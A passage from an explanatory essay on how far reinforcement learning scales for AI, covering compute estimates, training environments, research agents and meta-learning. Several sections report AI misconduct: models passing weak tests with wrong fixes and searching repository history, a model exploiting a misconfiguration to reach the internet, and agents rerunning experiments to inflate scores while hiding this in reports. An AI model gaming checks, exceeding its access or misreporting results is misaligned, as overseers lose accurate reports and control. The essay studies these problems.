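On easy problems, the extra attempts mostly helped the model get the answer right every time instead of some of the time, while on hard problems they helped it find rare solutions. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a group of eight attempts contains a success about 8% of the time, and a group of 128 does so about 72% of the time. Larger groups also spread the improvement more evenly across problems, which helps because learning one problem can make a model worse at others.

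The best number of attempts per problem was lower on the hard set. Large groups of attempts there used much of the budget on problems the model still couldn't solve, while smaller groups left more updates for problems where it had begun to succeed. Microsoft's recipe deals with this more directly by making 16 attempts at a problem and continuing to 128 only if between 5% and 80% of the 16 succeed.

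More computation also helped less when there were too few problems. With 6,000 training problems, Cheng and colleagues still got gains at 512 attempts per problem. With only 500, the model began to overfit: it kept improving on the problems it practised but got worse on new ones. Microsoft collected more than 5 million problems for its own training in science, mathematics and competitive programming. For a kind of work with only a few hundred usable tasks, more computation might stop helping quite early.

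### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

None of these studies covers the largest commercial models, whose developers publish little about their RL. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) uses the few charts that OpenAI had released to compare two ways of using more computation. A developer can use it for RL during training or for *inference* (running the finished model), mostly by letting the model write more tokens before it answers.

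When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published two graphs of accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition. One showed accuracy rising with RL computation and the other with inference, each over about a hundredfold range. Ord's argument runs as follows:

1. A hundredfold increase in inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase.
2. A hundredfold increase in RL raised it from about 33% to 66%, or a little over 16 points for each tenfold increase.
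3. The RL line is therefore about half as steep, and RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain.
4. Going from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold increases in inference, so it takes four in RL, which is a factor of 10,000.

Small errors in reading the graphs change the answer a lot. If we treat the rounded percentages as exact, the answer is about 4,300. Ord found support in a later chart, where accuracy on a version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as RL computation grew 10,000-fold from early o1 training to o3. He also found that o3, which had about ten times as much RL as o1, matched o1's performance with about a third of the tokens, as his rule predicts. GPT-5 also matched o3 with about a third of the tokens, but this is weaker support because Ord infers GPT-5's extra RL from the rule he is checking.

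Ord then estimates how much more RL it would take to match one step in the GPT series, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each step used about 100 times more pretraining. Other researchers had estimated that this improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference, which by Ord's rule equals a million times more RL. He calls this an educated guess, and notes that it fits his argument that rewards carry very little information.

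RL had been a bargain in spite of this, because developers started with so little of it. The table shows what the next tenfold increase in RL does to the total cost of training, if pretraining stays the same:

| RL computation as a share of pretraining | Total training cost after ten times more RL |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| 10% | 1.8 times as much |
| 100% | 5.5 times as much |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times as much |

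In October 2025, in an earlier version of the article, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord thought developers might be able to afford one more tenfold increase in RL computation. In the November version, he allowed for a further increase of 10 or 100 times. After that, he thinks developers will have to rely on longer and longer answers, which they pay for every time someone uses the model, whereas they pay for training once.

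### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts part of this. It agrees that when a model can solve a task by thinking longer, doing so is often cheaper than more RL, and that RL helps largely by enabling models to make good use of long outputs. But RL also enables models to do tasks that no amount of extra thinking would have solved before, so its gains on those tasks can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of inference.

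Epoch also objects that Ord is reading slopes from a few points on charts with the numbers removed. In his November version, Ord partly addresses this by reproducing a copy of the o1 graphs that shows relative amounts of computation, but the points are still few and all come from one company.

Epoch puts more emphasis on better algorithms, which can change the slope. It points out that in experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as the group-comparison method's, although at much smaller scale. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases needed, which reduces Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100. OpenAI had little reason to make its RL efficient at the time of o1 and o3, when RL was a small part of the total cost, so there was probably room for improvement.

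The cost of inference has also been falling. To get about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of ability generally falls five- to tenfold each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, since small models that have learned from larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and are often less robust elsewhere.

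The figure of 10,000 is too unreliable to plan around. Ord's point about the starting level is much stronger, because it follows from arithmetic. Once RL uses as much computation as pretraining, developers can no longer multiply it by ten without greatly increasing the total. How much this slows progress depends on how fast RL methods improve. Ord considers another millionfold increase in RL computation impossible in the foreseeable future. But Alexander took a growth rate of 10.7 times a year from Epoch's data on AI training in general. If effective RL computation, which also counts improvements in algorithms, grew that fast, it would increase a millionfold in about six years, though no one has shown that RL can sustain that rate.

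### RL's share of training computation

Whether developers can still scale up RL at little extra cost depends on how much they already do, and the public evidence is patchy. At the low end, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL used 3.75% as much computation as its pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. They also report that RL computation grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, with a similar jump from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. In June 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis still described developers' spending on RL as generally small compared with pretraining.

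A month later, xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had used about as much computation on RL for Grok 4 as on pretraining. Ord guessed in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that level but had not quite reached it. SemiAnalysis later wrote that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so its gains over those 18 months came from RL and other training after pretraining. If that is right, it shows how far a company could get without a new base model, but not how much computation this took.

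*Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, says that the coding company Cursor disclosed using more computation on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the base model. The article also claims that this has happened at the leading developers generally, but one coding model isn't enough to show that.

Microsoft has published more about its plans for RL than about the share of its computation that goes to RL. Republic World's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI* reports that Microsoft's RL system, Rocket, can support runs lasting several weeks or months on thousands of GPUs. Microsoft is using it to train MAI-Base-2, a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. Rocket can recover from hardware failures without restarting a run, and it limits the numerical mismatches that ruined earlier runs. Microsoft says the model has already surpassed Claude Opus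 4.8 on a collection of reasoning tests, including some private ones that outsiders can't check.

Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that pretraining the same model took 38 days on 16,000 GPUs. That is about 14.6 million GPU-hours. An RL run would use about 7% of that total on 2,000 GPUs for three weeks, or 118% on 8,000 GPUs for three months. Both runs would fit the description of Rocket, so we can infer little from it about RL's actual share.

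GPU-hours also overstate RL's share of the computation. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that RL uses 5% to 20% of a processor's maximum speed and pretraining 15% to 35%, because chips are less busy when generating answers than when training on them. At the midpoints of those ranges, an hour of RL does half as much computation as an hour of pretraining. Two developers could therefore report quite different shares for the same run if one counted GPU-hours and the other counted operations.

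### From one set of tasks to another

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to scores on problems from the same collection that the model trained on. This is the usual practice in pretraining research, and they argue that outside tests may not be the right measure for studying predictable scaling. Some of the gains did carry over, since the larger runs also improved on the AIME, which was not part of the collection. But in runs with few problems per update, scores on outside tests stopped rising while scores on the original collection kept improving, so a developer who tracked only the original collection would have missed the plateau.

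Training can improve a model on some tasks while making it worse at others. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed 128 times in a row, it got much worse at easier ones. Adding some easier problems to the training largely prevented this. The Craftax agents similarly became worse at fighting while their overall results improved. A single score can still rise smoothly because it combines the gains and losses.

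A scaling law fitted to one task also has to be refitted for the next. Refitting requires many similar tasks, a way to score them, and small runs in which the model sometimes succeeds. Khatri and colleagues had to exclude roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run to get reliable curves. A developer can meet these conditions for mathematics problems or software bugs, but there may be no such small runs for choosing a laboratory's next experiment. A smooth curve for mathematics can't be used to calculate how much additional mathematics training would improve a model's choice of experiments.

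## Tasks in the real world, where tries are slow and hard to score

Karnofsky also doubted that anyone could give a system enough tries at the task that matters. Even a method that could learn science from a million projects would be of little use unless somebody could run and judge that many.

### A million tries

For illustration, a learner might need a million tries at a task, with each try lasting either one minute or one month.

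| | One-minute tries | One-month tries |
|---|---|---|
| Total time, one after another | 1.9 years | 83,000 years |
| Copies needed to finish in a year | 2 | 83,000 |
| Copies needed to finish in a month | 23 | 1,000,000 |

Running extra copies eventually stops helping, because the model has to finish some tries before it can improve. If all million month-long tries run at once, the model gets a single update. Splitting them into 100 rounds of 10,000 takes more than eight years. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had 10,400 updates, and at one a month, that many would take nearly 870 years. Developers can update a model while some tries are still running, but those tries then come partly from an out-of-date version of it.

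A model might do a month of human work in less than a month, though. If it works 50 times as fast as a person and nothing else holds it up, the 100 rounds take about two months. This speed would help with programming or mathematics, but not with tasks that require growing cells or waiting for a customer to reply.

The computing might also be affordable. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that in October the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 of coding agents a day at list prices, and that agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day. If both figures describe the same typical researcher, an agent's working day costs about $420, and a million tries of 21 working days each would cost about $9 billion. That is far less than the million trillion dollars in Karnofsky's essay, which assumed a much larger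 model and many more tries.

The harder part is finding a million month-long projects worth attempting, and a way to score them.

### Building places to practise

A training *environment* for a language model consists of a task, the software and files the model works with, and a check that computes the reward. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) describes how trainers teach a model to use banking websites by building a copy that covers almost every step a user might take. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, told Kantrowitz that more than half of its training work now involves RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

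Developers started with reinforcement learning environments for mathematics and code. People Epoch AI interviewed said that environments for office work, such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets, were growing rapidly. They also said it was hard to produce more environments without lowering their quality, partly because someone has to coordinate and check the work of a growing number of task builders.

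Inc. Russia reports on Halluminate, a nine-person company in San Francisco that builds simulated financial work. In one of its test tasks, an agent has to edit a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and the notes of four meetings. The terms change along the way, so the agent has to find the latest instructions and make only the requested changes. Deal specialists wrote and checked the 88 tasks in the test, and the best of seven leading models averaged 51%.

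This kind of material is expensive. Halluminate's chief executive says that the company's annualised revenue is above $50 million and that its customers include four of the five large American developers of closed models. Another start-up, Micro1, pays between $100,000 and $2 million for the internal data of one medium-sized company, according to Inc. Russia. One use of such data is to build a simulation in which a model learns the company's work.

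Running the tasks costs money too. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a model will soon write about 500,000 tokens per attempt at a task. At $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts per task, one task costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 if developers use it five times. With 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the figures are $120 and $600. A developer who saves $100 on a badly made task may therefore waste several times that on computation. Mechanize sells RL tasks, so it benefits if developers believe that good ones are worth paying for, but its reasoning is sound.

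Training a model for a narrow task can still be very cheap. Corbitt's *How to Train Your Agent* describes an assistant that answers questions by searching email. Training it took about $80 of processor time and one week of an engineer's work. It answered 96% of questions correctly, compared with 90% for OpenAI's much larger o3. The model was small, the episodes were short, and the answers were easy to check.

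Environments also become less useful as models improve, because a model learns nothing from problems it always solves. Halluminate's chief executive estimates that the difficulty has to double every six to eight months for environments to remain useful to the leading developers. If he is right, a fixed set of tasks soon becomes too easy, and the supply of new ones depends on specialists who have other work to do. AI could build some of the environments, but it isn't very good at this yet. According to iXBT, OpenAI's agents succeed at only 29% of tasks that ask them to create environments for training or evaluation.

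### Checks that accept wrong answers

Scoring can go wrong even in software, which should be one of the easiest fields to score because a test either passes or fails. The data company Snowflake found that nearly a third of the programming tasks in three public collections would reward a wrong fix.

Each task has a description of a problem, a correct fix and a set of tests. The usual validation confirms only that the tests fail before the correct fix and pass after it. Snowflake gave an agent the correct fix, the tests and a way to run them, and told it to write a plausible but wrong fix. Its fixes passed the tests on 5,351 of the 17,861 tasks that had survived the usual validation.

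In one case, Python had renamed its EnumMeta class to EnumType, and the task was to make the same change in another program. The tests checked only that the new name existed, so a single line making it an alias for the old name passed all 20 tests without renaming anything.

Snowflake's agent was trying to cheat and could see the tests, which a model in training usually can't, so an ordinary learner may find by chance a way to cheat on fewer tasks than the audit counted. A training experiment gives a better idea of the damage. Snowflake had the agent write stronger tests for 4,889 of the faulty tasks, then trained a model on those tasks twice, once with each set of tests. By update 250, the model trained with the original tests passed 40.9% of the tasks on every attempt, and the model trained with the stronger tests passed 29.0%. But many of the first model's passing fixes didn't work, and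 the second model did better on new problems at every point where Snowflake compared them.

Models can take some shortcuts even when the tests are sound. Training environments often include a repository's whole history, so a model can look up how a programmer later fixed the bug. In one run that left the history in place, the share of attempts in which the model searched it rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 updates.

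RL reinforces a cheat by the same process that reinforces a rare correct solution. If 5% of attempts cheat, about 56% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one cheat. On a bug that the model can't yet fix honestly, the attempt that cheats may be the only one rewarded, so the update makes cheating more likely and more tries make the problem worse.

These shortcuts also inflate test results. Snowflake examined 60 attempts at a programming benchmark and found that a model had taken a shortcut in 19 of them, which raised its score by 15 points. Snowflake now deletes the history and also blocks network access, because the fix is often online too.

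OpenAI has also cut models off from the internet for safety. NDTV reports that it halted training of its most capable models after one exploited a misconfiguration to get limited internet access, and resumed RL on 1 October 2026 with internet access barred. A model trained this way can't practise on the live web, so it can learn only from what developers have copied into its environment.

### Grading work that has no answer key

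No test suite can grade a contract, a literature review or a research plan. *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026) discusses ways to train on such work, including *rubrics*, which are lists of things a good answer should contain, and language models that act as judges. For the contract task, a rubric might give points for following the latest instructions, using current data and leaving the other clauses alone. The judge reads the work and awards the points, which become the reward.

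A rubric works best where experts agree on what good work contains. What makes work original is harder to list in advance, and model judges seem unreliable at judging it. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes in the evaluation set-up can produce very different verdicts on the same kind of question. A model trained on such verdicts would partly learn the quirks of the set-up.

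In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents write research papers and revise them using feedback from AI reviewing tools. Human experts then graded the papers. The AI reviewers found many of the flaws the experts later raised. But on one paper, the agent's own reviewer mostly gave a "weak reject" to work the experts rejected outright, and one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

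A lenient judge can still be useful for RL. When training compares scores within a group, a judge that adds a point to every score gives the same training signal as a strict one. But the judge must rank better papers above worse ones, and we can't determine whether it does from two rejected papers.

Human judges aren't a reliable standard either. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the AI conference NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

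We can estimate how many more tries a learner needs when its judge is unreliable. Suppose half of all attempts deserve to pass, and the judge gets a quarter of its verdicts wrong at random. Each verdict then provides about 0.19 bits of information instead of 1, so the learner needs roughly five times as many tries. This is a nuisance when a try takes a minute, but it could end the project when a try takes a month.

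Random mistakes average out, but if a judge consistently prefers confident prose or long reference lists, more training will make the prose more confident and the lists longer. The interviewees in the Epoch AI study consistently named resistance to this sort of gaming as a key mark of a good environment, and said it takes many rounds of revision to achieve.

### Robots and simulated rooms

Physical tasks can be short and easy to judge, but somebody has to set up each try. Suppose a robot takes two minutes to fold a shirt and another minute to get the next one ready. A million tries take 50,000 hours, which 100 robots working 20 hours a day could finish in 25 days. A well-funded company could afford that for one task. It would also have to repair the robots, untangle the shirts and decide which ones were properly folded, and it would have to repeat much of this work for a new task, such as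 folding towels.

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder argues that developers should do most of this practice in simulation. He expects them to train robots the way they train language models, with a long stage of imitation and then RL. At present, developers train robots mainly to copy people and then have people correct the mistakes. Vedder thinks this can't make robots reliable, because people would have to repeat the process for every new task. Robot makers also lack data for the imitation stage on the scale of the internet's text.

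Vedder proposes to reconstruct real settings in a conventional physics simulator, train the robot there with RL, and transfer what it learns to the real machine. Tries are easy to run in the simulator, which can reset the shirts automatically. He has "a high degree of confidence" in this approach, but he also describes it as the one research problem left to solve, so its success is still a prediction.

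Engineers understand the mechanics of a drawer or a cup quite well, so simulation may work for these objects as it did for OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand. Cloth, liquids and soft food are harder to simulate. A robot that learns to fold shirts in a simulator may still need a lot of practice on real ones, though far less than if it had started with real shirts.

### Agents that attempt research

In 2026 several groups tested how much research AI agents can do in AI itself, a field that suits agents unusually well because its experiments run on computers.

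Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, present early results from InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI. An agent has to invent a method of training language models that beats SDPO, a strong recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models tested had not seen the SDPO paper and worked offline, so they had to do everything from thinking of an idea to analysing the results.

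Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, and neither came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method got 35% of it. The method also slowed training, and at equal running time the part of it that counted got 15%. Even this seems to have come from copying methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

Both models claimed success. They repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best results, so lucky variation made their methods look better than they were. Their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol didn't mention its own reruns in its report.

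Coming up with the idea was only one obstacle. GPT-6 Astra, which had apparently memorised details of the SDPO paper, got the highest score with a partial copy of the method but fell short of the original. Fable 5 fell short even when the researchers gave it the paper's text. InnovationEval has so far used only one paper, so the percentages could be quite different for another.

The test by Kirgis and colleagues was more open-ended because it had no score to improve. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 for model use, extra money for processors and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

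The agents did all the engineering without help. They read the literature, set up the processors and ran hundreds of experiments. They proposed directions much like the authors' own, but dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When the AI reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. Each spent less than half of its budget, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline.

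A repeat on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, had nearly all the same problems. Still, the study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were grading AI-written work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also acknowledges that its leading authors are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI. Not all of their collaborators shared that position, and some of them disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or just got stuck on an early idea.

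Sherburn (2026) found much more favourable results with *TasteVal*, a benchmark that measures how well a model chooses experiments. The researchers set a problem and a score, and a separate agent writes all the code, so the model only decides what to try next and interprets the results. On eight tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the best human expert's score with 2.3 times less computation, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.3 figure runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true saving in computation could be small.

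Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the other two tests, which may explain part of the difference in results. The tasks also differ in who defines success. In TasteVal, the model always gets feedback on whether its score has gone up, while the agents in the shadow study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide what would count as progress, and they did worst at this. Models seem to be good at choosing the next experiment when someone else has defined success.

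If agents were already speeding up research a great deal, faster progress should be visible somewhere. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at the records for seven problems in which people try to make algorithms more efficient, such as compressing text and training a small language model quickly. As of August, none showed a clear acceleration, even though AI had contributed to two. METR did see changes in mathematics and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, where a checker can confirm a success.

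### What the developers report about themselves

AI companies have far more data on agents at work than any outside group, but they choose what to publish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By the company's count, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the tasks of four to eight hours that an AI classifier judged successful.

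The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimates for work that agents finish on their own:

| Kind of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from a change in which tasks researchers give the agents. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 35% for launching one and 25% for writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. OpenAI's staff credited people with most of the central ideas behind its recent models.

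The figures are much lower at a higher standard of reliability. After adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The figure for Google is about nine minutes. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview reaches the same success rate on four-hour tasks. Naam concludes that forecasts based on the benchmark badly overstate what AI can do in real work. He seems right about reliability, but an agent that finishes nearly half of its three-hour tasks is still useful if a person can quickly tell which ones succeeded.

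Anthropic has published less detail. It says AI is speeding up its research, and METR examined its internal data. According to Naam, METR estimated that Anthropic's index of model ability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement.

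### Whether more tries would fix the failures

All of this is evidence about what models could do in 2026, but it is much weaker evidence about RL as a method. The models had learned from pretraining, imitation and RL together, and none of the tests separates the contributions. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train one model with RL on a large number of open-ended projects and check whether it got better at new ones.

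Kirgis and colleagues' agents gave up early on good ideas, ignored their remaining budget and stopped before the work was good enough. These failures could mean that models have had too little of the right practice. A short programming task with a test suite rarely penalises these habits, because the tests determine when the work is finished. Rewards for whole projects might correct them. But we would see the same failures if RL were bad at teaching judgement, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

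We can at least estimate the money and expert time this practice would take. Each of the Opus 4.8 runs cost about $1,200 in model fees, so a million of them would cost $1.2 billion, plus the cost of processors. Reviewing the papers is a bigger obstacle. If an expert needs two days per paper, a million papers would take nearly 9,000 person-years, and only people who know a question well can judge the answer. A thousand papers would take about nine person-years, which any large AI company could arrange.

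InnovationEval uses a score instead of an expert, but it needs far more computation. A million attempts at 3,000 GPU-hours each would take about 200 times as many GPU-hours as Microsoft spent on pretraining its nearly 3-trillion-parameter model. A thousand attempts would take about a fifth of that pretraining total. So trial and error on whole research projects is feasible if a pretrained model can learn from thousands of tries, but impractical for now if it needs millions.

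The score would also have to be much harder to game. If a developer had used InnovationEval's raw results as a reward, Fable 5 and Sol would have earned some of it by rerunning the same experiment until they got lucky. The developer could prevent this by repeating every promising method several times from fresh starting points and rewarding only the average, but each try would then take several times as much compute.

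## Meta-learning: training systems to need fewer tries

If a developer can arrange thousands of tries at whole research projects but not millions, a model has to learn a lot from each one. Meta-learning aims to make this possible. Karnofsky suggested it in 2021 as a way to reduce the training needed, although he knew of no great success with it then. It has since worked in simulated worlds and in language models, mostly on new tasks that resemble the training tasks. Its value for research depends on how well the skill of learning carries over to less similar tasks.

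### The two loops

Meta-learning has an *inner loop*, in which the system learns a single task, and an *outer loop*, which trains the system across many tasks so that the inner loop works better. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used RL in the outer loop to learn an RL method for the inner loop.

One meta-learning method trains a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step the network receives the current observation, its last action, the reward and a signal that shows whether the episode has ended. It plays several episodes of the same task in a row, called a *trial*, and keeps its memory throughout. Each new trial starts with a new task and an empty memory. An ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the network's weights between trials, but they stay fixed during a trial, so the network can store what it learns about the task only in its memory.

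Leaving out the discount on later rewards, the network's objective is to maximise

J(θ) = E[ Σᵢ Σₜ rᵢₜ ]

- θ stands for the network's weights.
- rᵢₜ is the reward at step t of episode i.
- Σᵢ adds up all n episodes of a trial, and Σₜ adds up the steps within each episode.
- E is the average over tasks drawn at random from the training set, and over chance events within each task.

Ordinary RL maximises the reward from one episode. Maximising the total reward across all the episodes in a trial encourages the network to use early episodes to identify what kind of task it faces.

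### Two slot machines

A choice between two slot machines, known as a two-armed bandit, shows why. Suppose machine A pays one coin on 60% of pulls in every task. Machine B pays one coin on every pull in half of the tasks and never pays in the other half. The player can't see which kind of task it has, and each pull is one episode.

If only one episode counts, A is the better choice, because it pays 0.6 coins on average and B pays 0.5. Ordinary RL would train a network to choose A every time.

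Now suppose that the total over n pulls counts. A player who always chooses A gets 0.6n coins on average. Another player tries B first, stays with it if it pays and switches to A if it doesn't. That player gets

0.5 + (n − 1) × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.5 + 0.8(n − 1)

With two pulls, trying B first earns 1.3 coins and always choosing A earns 1.2. With ten pulls, the totals are 7.7 and 6. Trying B earns 0.1 coins less on the first pull and 0.2 more on every later one. The policy gradient credits the first pull with everything that follows in the trial, so it makes testing B more likely. The developer doesn't have to add a curiosity bonus. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, explains that maximising reward over several episodes creates an implicit need to explore as fast as possible.

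Duan and colleagues tested their network on bandits with 5 to 50 machines and random payout rates. They compared it with several strategies designed by people, including the Gittins index, which is optimal for a version of the problem with endless pulls and discounted rewards. The table gives the average number of coins won:

| Machines | Pulls | Random choice | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
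| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network had learned a strategy about as good as the best human designs, except on the largest problem. To find out why it did worse there, the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins strategy, and it did as well as the Gittins strategy itself. So the network could carry out the better strategy, but RL in the outer loop had failed to find it.

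Duan and colleagues found a similar pattern in random tasks with ten states and five actions. RL² scored higher than the best human-designed method over 10 episodes (156.2 points to 150.2) but lower over 100 episodes (1,913.7 to 1,973.9). They suggest that the outer loop's problem gets harder as the number of episodes grows. For the outer loop, a whole trial is like one long episode, and the benefit of a good early experiment may come hundreds of steps later. Meta-learning therefore moves some of the difficulty of delayed rewards into the outer loop, where developers may be able to use cheaper tasks.

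### A robot hand and a simulated world

OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube in simulation. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that automatically generates randomised simulations of increasing difficulty. Because the physics differs between simulations, no fixed set of movements works well in all of them, but a network with memory can do better by observing how the cube responds and adapting its grip.

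The group reports "clear signs of emergent meta-learning" in its policies with memory. The training objective didn't directly reward meta-learning, which arose because the simulations varied and the network could remember recent events. The real hand was one more environment whose physics the network had to infer. This form of meta-learning is useful for robots, since all the outer-loop practice happens in software and only the short inner loop needs a real machine. But all these environments were versions of the same task, with the same hand and the same kind of cube.

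DeepMind's AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, had to handle a wider range of goals. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares it with people on 30 hand-written tasks it had not trained on. Both attempted each task several times and improved with more attempts. On most tasks, AdA's scores rose about as fast as people's or faster, especially over the first few attempts. Across the wider test set, extra attempts improved AdA's performance on more than 80% of tasks.

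AdA is good evidence that a network can adapt to a new task within a few tries without changing its weights. But it was trained in the same simulated world, so it had already learned how things there behave. A different world, with entirely unfamiliar objects, controls and rules, would be a harder test.

### In-context learning

Language models show a similar ability, although developers didn't train them on slot machines or mazes to get it. If a prompt contains a few reviews labelled with the invented words "blick" for praise and "dax" for complaints, a model can usually label the next one correctly. This is called *in-context learning*. The model improves within a single run from what it has seen so far, without changing its weights. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea's prominence to GPT-3, which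 OpenAI released in 2020.

Pretraining can produce this ability because it too has two loops. The inner loop is reading one document, and the outer loop is training on billions of them. If a report introduces a new abbreviation on page one and uses it again on page ten, a model that picks up the meaning on page one will predict page ten better. Training then strengthens whatever in the network made that possible. Some studies cited by Lin and colleagues suggest that the network runs something like an optimisation algorithm as it reads.

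If in-context learning counts as meta-learning, Karnofsky's remark was already too pessimistic when he made it, because GPT-3 could learn simple tasks from a few examples. People now routinely use language models this way. But in-context learning is a limited success for his purpose, because learning from examples is easier than learning by trial and error. During pretraining, a model reads text without deciding what happens next, so it is never rewarded for choosing an informative action. In the slot machine example, pretraining could teach a model to interpret the results of pulling B, but it doesn't directly train the model to pull B. Lin and colleagues report that even leading models were unreliable at learning from their own interactions.

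### Training language models over several attempts

Since late 2025, researchers have used the RL² objective to train language models to explore. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presented a method called LaMer. A model with 4 billion parameters gets up to three attempts at a task. After a failure, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong and makes a plan, then restarts from the same position with its notes and the record of its earlier attempts. A successful attempt ends the trial.

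The model's first attempt gets credit for later success. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards from three attempts, the return from the start of the first is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃

if we leave out discounting within each attempt. The researchers usually set γ to 0.6. In the slot machine example with three pulls, testing machine B then costs 0.1 coins and brings a later gain of 0.2 × (0.6 + 0.36), or about 0.19, so it is worthwhile. With γ at 0.3 the gain is only about 0.08, and the model should choose A. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a value of 0.6 worked best for two environments and 0.9 for Minesweeper, where early clicks reveal more about the board.

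They compared LaMer with GiGPO, the best of the ordinary RL methods they tried. GiGPO trained on 24 separate attempts per task, and LaMer on eight trials of up to three attempts each. The environments were Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; Minesweeper; and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives the share of tasks that the models solved within one and three attempts:

| Environment | GiGPO, one attempt | GiGPO, three attempts | LaMer, one attempt | LaMer, three attempts |
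|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

In Minesweeper and WebShop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better after three. We'd expect this from a model that uses its first attempt partly to gather information.

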